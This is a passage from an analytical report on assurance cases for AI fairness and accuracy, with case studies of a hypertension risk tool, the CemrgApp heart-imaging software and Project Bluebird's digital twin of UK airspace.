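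The deployment claims concern clinicians as well as patients. Kaas and colleagues ask whether a prediction should count as a second opinion from a junior colleague or a senior one, and what happens to a clinician who overrules the tool and is wrong. Without clear answers, clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for failures of the whole system. If the hospital also expects clinicians to monitor the tool, the case needs a justification for why that is fair, perhaps that they receive extra pay or give up other duties, and evidence that they can monitor it reliably.

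### Why a fairness score would leave gaps

There are several fairness scores and they can disagree, so publishing one, though simpler, may not be enough to show that the tool is fair. The invented figures below show how the hypertension tool might perform for two groups with different underlying risks.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Develop hypertension | 200 | 400 |
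| Labelled high risk | 200 | 400 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 150 | 300 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 50 | 100 |

By two measures, the tool treats the groups equally. In both, a high-risk label is right 75% of the time, and the tool finds 75% of the patients who go on to develop hypertension. But it gives false alarms to 50 of the 800 healthy patients in group A (6%) and 100 of the 600 in group B (17%), so it fails "predictive equality", which requires equal false alarm rates. It also fails "statistical parity", which requires equal shares of each group to receive the label. Better tuning can't make the tool equal on every measure, because when the groups' underlying risks differ, no tool that raises false alarms can equalise how often the label is right, the share of cases found and the false alarm rate all at once.

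The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. *Fair by design* points out that the company behind COMPAS never published its reasons for preferring one measure to another. A TEA case would have to give those reasons, which people could then dispute.

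Even a well-chosen score covers only the people in the test data. It can't show that the sample left out patients with poor access to care, or that clinicians bear an unfair share of the blame. Developers can also game a score. In the example, they could achieve statistical parity without helping anyone by labelling 200 more randomly chosen patients in group A as high risk.

Scores are still necessary, but *Fair by design* reports no error rates for separate patient groups, so its example lacks the most direct evidence about discrimination. Burr and colleagues show how misleading an average can be with an example of 100 imagined patients, of whom a tool diagnoses 98 correctly. The two misdiagnosed patients are the only two from a minority group, so the tool is 98% accurate overall but always wrong for that group.

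Claims about process can't fill this gap. At a workshop where researchers drafted claims for the diabetes tool, several struggled to write claims about fairness itself rather than just good project management. A diverse team with careful records could still build a model that works badly for older women. Evidence about the team would make its good intentions more credible, but only test results could show how well the model worked for those patients.

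### CemrgApp: arguing by attribute

The other case in the digital health report concerns CemrgApp, open-source software for analysing heart images. Its team narrowed the case to one component, the Scar Quantification Tool, which measures scar tissue in the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers. Researchers use the tool, but clinics don't yet use it for diagnosis.

The argument has one strategy for each of the four attributes of fairness, where the hypertension case goes through the lifecycle. The team drafted six property claims under them, and three have evidence in the published diagram:

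- The tool reduces unwanted variation between operators, supported by a reproducibility study.
- Its interface is intuitive, supported by an operating protocol written with clinicians.
- It is open source and easy to access, supported by its public code and licence.

The other three claims, about patient engagement, computing costs and discrimination, have no evidence attached. The discrimination claim matters most for fairness. The team balanced the training data by sex (42% female) but lacked diverse enough data to test accuracy across other groups. The reproducibility study provides little support for this claim, because a tool can give every operator the same wrong answer for the same kind of patient.

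Arguing by attribute makes this gap easy to see because non-discrimination has its own branch with nothing at the bottom. A lifecycle argument shows more clearly who has to do what and when. Burr and colleagues leave open whether teams can fully combine the two approaches. TEA's link rules would let a team make a claim for each attribute and put a lifecycle strategy beneath each claim, but with four attributes and 12 stages, the team would have 48 combinations to consider.

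### Building the case alongside the project

Kaas and colleagues want teams to consider fairness from the planning stage onwards. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* advises users to start a case early in design. Burr and Leslie borrow a phased approach from safety engineering, in which the team first outlines the argument and the evidence it expects to collect, then fills in the details as the design develops, and finally adds results from testing and use.

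The main reason to start early is that problems become harder to fix later. A team that finds a gap in its records before training can choose different records. If it found the gap after deployment, it would have to retrain and retest the model, and some patients might already have received worse care.

This is plausible, but neither case study tests it. The York researchers published their model in 2023, before *Fair by design* appeared, so the fairness analysis could only identify unjustified choices after the team had made them. The CemrgApp team reported that drafting a case helped it reflect and learn the method, but this is a self-report from one exercise. Burr and Leslie acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive even for safety cases. Accidents are rare in the industries that use them, and practice varies so much between industries that the effect of a safety case is hard to isolate.

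In describing both the platform and the mental health work, the Turing Institute lists time and organisational capacity as limitations, especially for large or scattered teams. At a workshop for the digital health report, practitioners said that ethical reflection usually starts only after someone identifies a specific risk or harm. They had more resources for security and data privacy, where legal requirements are firm.

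Burr and Leslie reply that the method organises work that a responsible team should do anyway, such as impact assessments and model documentation. They also recommend using it in proportion to the risk, so a low-risk project might use the lifecycle only to guide discussion and keep a short record. This is sensible for a small team, but the team has to judge the risk before doing the work that might reveal it. Burr and colleagues similarly criticise risk-based regulation because it can neglect "low-risk" systems until they combine into something more serious. As a reasonable compromise, every team could answer the 12 stage questions briefly and write a full argument only where the answers are worrying.

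A team that starts early can still be biased, and may even become more attached to its conclusion, because it writes the goal claim before it has any results. To counter this bias, Burr and colleagues want teams to expose their cases to "public reason" by giving reasons that other people could reasonably accept and letting them object. Burr and Leslie respond in the same way to the worry about "ethics-washing", where an organisation uses ethical language to cover up a bad project, arguing that missing steps are easier to find in a published argument.

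Stakeholders can also take part before publication. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* provides a template and asks people affected by a system to help fill it in and validate the result, which may change the template itself. This is a better safeguard than publication alone, because an outsider can criticise only what the team chose to write down. But the hypertension example doesn't show it working, because the only consultation *Fair by design* reports is with a clinician, even though the paper calls for patients to work with developers from the earliest stages. Confidentiality can also limit outside review. When a team can't publish evidence, Burr and Leslie suggest independent auditors and versions of the case with different levels of detail.

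Keeping the case up to date also takes work. CemrgApp's developers keep adjusting their model as clinicians supply newly labelled images, and each adjustment could introduce a new bias. The lifecycle helps developers see which parts of a case need attention. If the York team retrained its model on the same records, its claims about where the data came from would still hold, but it would need new test results. Claims can also become false even if the model stays the same, because patients and clinical practice change.

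Burr and Leslie call an assurance case a "living document", so someone has to notice when it is out of date. Kaas and colleagues doubt that clinicians should be responsible for monitoring the hypertension tool, even though they are the obvious people to notice when it starts to go wrong. Monitoring could distract clinicians from their patients, and they may see too little of the tool's overall performance to know when it needs an update.

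## Case two: arguing that a digital twin of UK airspace is accurate enough

Project Bluebird is a research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control. It develops AI agents that could one day direct aircraft or advise human controllers. Trying an untested agent on real flights would be dangerous, so the project built a digital twin, a virtual representation of the airspace that takes in data from the real one and predicts how aircraft will move. Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the partners planned a trial for 2026. An agent would receive live flight data and give instructions to virtual copies of the aircraft inside the twin, and the researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty.

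An agent trained in an unrealistic twin may learn habits that fail with real traffic. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues published a TEA assurance case for the twin's accuracy. All seven authors work for the Turing Institute or NATS, and one of them, Christopher Burr, helped to design TEA. Their paper therefore shows how TEA's designers intend people to use the method, but it is weak evidence that outsiders could use it equally well.

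### The goal claim and its context

The goal claim is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". The team chose this goal over safety because the twin is used only to train and test agents and does not control real aircraft. If NATS used the twin in live operations, it would also need a safety argument, which would depend partly on this one.

Six context elements define the terms in the claim.

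| Element | Term | Meaning in this case |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | En route UK airspace | Civil flights between 19,500 and 66,000 feet in the area of the London Area Control Centre |
| C2 | Basic Training | The exercises, training sector and flight simulator of NATS's college, plus simplified practice sectors |
| C3 | Digital twin | Software that replays recorded flights and predicts new ones |
| C4 | Sufficient fidelity | Everything relevant is present, in enough detail, and behaves plausibly |
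| C5 | Sufficient accuracy | The twin matches real data closely enough on a chosen measure |
| C6 | Intended uses | Estimating the effects of instructions to aircraft, in order to train and test AI agents |

C1 makes the claim narrower than "UK airspace" suggests. The claim excludes drones, helicopters and most military flights, and the twin has only a simplified version of the busy lower airspace around London's airports.

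C6 determines what the team has to test. The most likely path of each aircraft might be enough for planning routes, but training agents also requires realistic variation. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent trained on perfectly predictable flights can learn those exact paths and then cope badly with real ones. The case therefore needs a claim about the spread of possible paths as well as the average path.

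Judging whether the twin's accuracy is "sufficient" requires a pass mark, and the clearest one is for the training exercises. College instructors suggested error limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, because smaller errors would hardly change which aircraft come into conflict. Pepper and colleagues compared the twin with 32 recorded runs of each of the 31 exercises and found average errors well below both limits.

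The limits are 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet, half the minimum separation between aircraft. If two simulated aircraft each drift by 2.5 nautical miles in opposite directions, the gap between them could be wrong by the full 5. An average can also hide a few badly simulated aircraft. Keane and colleagues propose checking the largest error on each flight, which would find them, but the published results are averages.

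The twin would need different tests for other uses. NATS (2026) announced that it had used the twin in autumn 2025 to assess applicants for controller training, a use that C6 doesn't cover. A recruitment test should be fair to applicants and predict how well they will do the job, and accurate flight paths aren't enough to establish either. NATS expects to know more about the results once the first group has been through the college.

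### Why each strategy depends on the one before

The argument has four strategies, which follow the data through the system.

| Strategy | What the team checks | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Data pipeline | Flight, instruction and weather data after cleaning | The real world |
| S2: Virtual environment | The twin's representation and replay of those data | The cleaned data |
| S3: Trajectory prediction | Predicted flight paths | The replay |
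| S4: AI agents | The connection to agents, and how people assess them | The twin's data and the standards for human controllers |

A fault in the recorded instructions shows why the order matters. NATS's system sometimes records "descend when ready" as "descend now". A simulated aircraft that follows the record starts descending too early, so the predictor looks wrong even though the error is in the data. The team corrects the record by using radar to find when the pilot actually began to descend.

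Separate strategies also help the team find where an error comes from. The twin updates every six seconds, in which time an airliner flying at 450 knots covers 0.75 nautical miles. Comparing predictions with the replay can't reveal the resulting error because both use the same six-second steps. The team therefore measures it under S2 by comparing the replay with the original radar data. S2 also covers instructions that the twin can't represent properly. For example, the twin has no holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed.

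Small errors at each stage can add up. If the replay were 1 mile from the radar track and the prediction 2 miles from the replay, the prediction could be 3 miles from the real aircraft. Keane and colleagues want to carry unavoidable errors forward into the uncertainty of the predictions, but only suggest possible methods. TEA has no link for dependence between strategies. The team could at least show the dependence in the diagram by attaching to S3 the assumption that the replay is accurate.

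S4 fits the goal claim less well than the others. Part of it concerns the twin, such as whether messages reach the agent intact and within about six seconds. But it also includes standards for the agents themselves, and how well an agent directs aircraft doesn't determine how accurate the twin is. Pepper and colleagues report that assessors rated one agent unsatisfactory in all four competencies in January 2025 and satisfactory in three of them that August, and they attribute much of the improvement to the twin's fidelity. But both assessments took place inside the twin, so the agent could have improved in the same way in an unrealistic one.

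### From radar data to evidence

Under S1, property claim P1 is that the cleaned data are realistic and relevant enough. P1 has a subclaim for each type of data. P1.1 covers radar and has subclaims of its own.

| Property claim | Evidence needed | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| P1.1.1: The data come from the right flights and airspace | A list of requirements, and filters that remove everything else | The altitude range in C1 |
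| P1.1.2: The data are complete | Checks for gaps in tracks, missing instructions and rarely sampled conditions | One radar position about every 6 seconds |
| P1.1.3: The data are timely | A check that their period suits the use, and a warning when live data arrive late | No maximum delay |

The team took these claims largely from draft guidance on machine learning by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), under which data should be complete and representative, and from data-quality dimensions published by the Data Management Association, a professional body. The team turned the "uniqueness" dimension into a requirement that no two flights share an identifier, and "consistency" into a check that measured and calculated altitudes agree.

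EASA's guidance also suggests ways to test the claims. To check completeness, a team can divide the possible conditions into small blocks, such as combinations of altitude, speed and wind, and see whether the data contains enough examples of each. The project has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, but these could still include few descents in unusually strong winds.

Using outside guidance makes it harder for a team to choose only claims that it can easily support, but the guidance doesn't specify how good the evidence must be. Keane and colleagues expect radar positions every six seconds but set no limit on how many may be missing. They also don't explain why flight predictor training data from July to September 2019 still represent today's traffic or flights in winter, which a full argument for timeliness would have to do.

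EASA doesn't regulate UK airspace, but the team expects the UK's Civil Aviation Authority to adopt similar rules. The team is looking for objectives that overlap with its own and isn't trying to meet future certification requirements. It left out much of EASA's material on safety, security, ethics and explainability, although S4 uses some of the explainability material for a claim that agents can explain their plans. The case also assumes that a team can assure the twin separately from each agent. Keane and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss problems that arise only when the twin and an agent interact.

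### Scenarios generated by a language model

The twin can replay real traffic and create practice scenarios. The software turns a sector into a simple grid, with points 20 nautical miles apart, and uses a language model to add aircraft. A user can specify the number of aircraft, the length of the scenario, the number of routes and how many aircraft should come into conflict.

The first of the paper's two detailed examples, or "deep dives", is about the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 model generates the scenario the user requested. Each language model has its own claim, so a team that switches models needs new evidence. The main evidence is a set of benchmarks, which rest on three assumptions.

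| Assumption | Justification |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks measure the right features | Each feature matches something that the user can specify |
| The tested ranges are suitable, such as 2 to 30 aircraft | They resemble the traffic that a controller would have to manage |
| The model must score 100% | Correct scenarios are necessary, and some models can achieve this |

In the test that varied the number of aircraft, the team kept the length at 12 time steps, with seven routes and seven intersections. It averaged the results over ten artificial sectors and checked that every request had a possible solution. GPT-5 came close to 100% on its first attempts and reached 100% on every measure after retrying with automated feedback on its mistakes.

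This is good evidence for the model and the checking software together. It is weaker evidence for requests that software can't easily check, such as two aircraft in line with a third crossing their path. For those, the team plans to have controllers rate the scenarios and to test whether rewording a request changes the result. The paper lists both as evidence for the claim but reports no results for either.

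The 100% score also depends on the grid. Aircraft on neighbouring points count as being in conflict. The team chose the 20-mile spacing partly based on controllers' experience and partly so that models could reasonably pass the benchmarks. A finer grid might be more realistic and produce lower scores. Agents also need scenarios that resemble real traffic as well as follow the request, so a separate claim covers realism.

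### The spread of descending aircraft

The other deep dive concerns the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in this airspace, during descent, the hardest phase to predict. The industry's standard model, the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), gives a single path for each type of aircraft. Real paths vary because aircraft differ in weight and because pilots and airlines fly differently. BADA calculates how fast altitude *h* changes from an energy balance:

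$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{T-\Delta T}{T}\cdot\frac{(T_{HR}-D)\,V_{TAS}}{m g_0}\cdot f(M)$$

Here $T_{HR}$ is thrust, $D$ is drag, $V_{TAS}$ is the aircraft's speed through the air and $mg_0$ is its weight. The first fraction corrects for air temperature, and $f(M)$ is the share of energy that goes into changing height instead of speed. During a descent, drag exceeds thrust, so the result is negative.

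Bluebird's predictor keeps this equation, which stops it from producing physically impossible flights, but learns drag and airspeed from past flights. For drag, it uses

$$D(h) = \mu_D(h) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(h)$$

where $\mu_D$ is the average drag at each altitude, the $\phi_i$ are typical ways in which flights depart from that average, and the weights $\alpha_i$ set how much of each to add. Airspeed has the same form. The predictor draws random weights for each simulated aircraft, in proportions that match the past flights, so each one descends a little differently. Setting all the weights to zero gives the average prediction.

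The claim is that the generated descents vary in the same way as real ones. The team tested this claim against flights kept out of training, using two measures. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

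| Quantity | Part of descent | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed | Upper | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Calibrated airspeed | Lower | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Rate of descent | Upper | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent | Lower | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to bottom of descent | Whole | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

The KS distance of 0.158 in the last row means that, at some point in the descent, the share of simulated aircraft that have reached the bottom differs from the real share by about 16 percentage points. The team assumes that calibrated airspeed, roughly the speed shown in the cockpit, is relevant because the model learns it directly and it indicates how far the aircraft travels. The team uses two measures because the KS distance finds the largest mismatch, while the Wasserstein distance is more sensitive to rare values and has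 familiar units.

The third assumption is that no fixed threshold applies. BADA can't provide one because it gives only a single path, and a reasonable value would depend on the aircraft and the amount of data. For now, the team checks whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of its own model do better than old ones. TEA's own guide requires that it be possible to show a property claim is false, but without a threshold, no result in the table could do that.

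The team could base a threshold on the twin's intended use. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute covers about 1,060 feet in 31.8 seconds, slightly more than the minimum vertical separation. The Wasserstein distance compares whole groups of flights, so no single prediction is necessarily wrong by that much. The team could test whether differences of this size change how often aircraft come into conflict, as the college instructors did when they suggested limits for the exercises.

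Matching the overall spread also doesn't guarantee good predictions for individual flights. The test for a separate claim would be whether the real aircraft falls within the predictor's 95% range 95% of the time, but the paper gives no results for this.

The average predictions have a clearer minimum standard, which is to beat BADA. In a test on one week of descending 737-800s, Pepper and colleagues found that their predictor had an average error of 566 feet per minute in rate of descent and 17 knots in airspeed, compared with 1,009 feet per minute and 23 knots for BADA. The test week began on 1 July 2019, within the period covered by the predictor's training data. Unless the team kept those flights out of training, the comparison favours its own model.

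### How complete the case is

Keane and colleagues describe the case as a map of the evidence the team must produce and the thresholds it must meet. They say they do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use. Pepper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, however, call the twin "quantitatively assured" in their conclusion. Keane and colleagues' more cautious description fits the evidence better, since several claims have no results and others have no pass mark.

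The team planned a workshop with regulators and other experts for March 2026 and intends to publish the full case on the TEA platform, but had apparently not done so by mid-2026. In April, the TEA platform's *Case Studies* listed four cases, on eye disease, crop damage, flooding and student assessment. The site also had an unlisted Bluebird case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. It is about whether controllers could understand an agent's advice in an imagined trial, and cites the accuracy paper only as further reading. The project has also released an open-source version of the twin, but its introductory page, Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, doesn't mention an assurance case.

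Outside reviewers can therefore examine the reasoning in the two deep dives but not most of the detailed claims. The full argument about prediction has separate claims for each common aircraft type and phase of flight. A weak result for one type could matter a lot in a sector where that type is common.

### Argument patterns for digital twins

Keane and colleagues built their strategies from the context and the available guidance. A team starting a similar case could begin with an argument pattern, a reusable template of strategies and claims for a given kind of goal. TEA's patterns for digital twins came from a 2024 project called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins (TEA-DT).

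The project set out to make the Gemini Principles practical. The Centre for Digital Built Britain published these in 2018 as shared values for digital twins, covering purpose, trust and function. The "Quality" principle is that data should be of appropriate quality, and Keane and colleagues place accuracy and fidelity mainly under it. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins*, by Burr, Anderson and colleagues, reports that workshops and surveys showed different priorities in different fields, with explainability important in healthcare, accuracy in environmental modelling and safety in infrastructure.

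The Alan Turing Institute and University of York describe three draft patterns that the TEA-DT project wrote with about 45 researchers and developers. They cover explainable twins in health, safe and fair twins in infrastructure, and accurate twins of the natural environment. The last is closest to Bluebird's case. In the project's *Accuracy Argument Pattern*, the goal is a twin that is accurate enough "across all operational use cases", and the strategies cover data, utility, verification and validation, and sustainability. Some claims have blanks for details such as the name of a data source.

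The Bluebird team could have taken much of S1 from the pattern, because its claims about data cover accuracy, completeness, uniqueness, timeliness, consistency and validity. The pattern also covers accuracy in extreme conditions, which would be a useful prompt for Bluebird because the team removes emergencies from its real-world data and would have to create them artificially.

A team could fill in every blank in the pattern without running the tests in the 737-800 example, and so miss important parts of the argument. The pattern doesn't separate errors in replay from errors in prediction. Its suggested measures, such as mean absolute error, compare predictions with correct answers, and none of its claims is about whether a range of predictions is as varied as reality.

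One claim in the draft seems to be the wrong way round. It requires a twin's robustness to be shown by validation in an environment "not sufficiently varied" from the training data, but a test of robustness needs an environment that differs from that data. A newcomer might copy the claim into a case without noticing the error. The project tells users to assume that many relevant claims are missing when they first approach the pattern, but finding them takes knowledge of the field. Bluebird's developers had controllers to help with this, and Karp and Iannotta report that controllers sometimes told them a simulated sector was the wrong shape.
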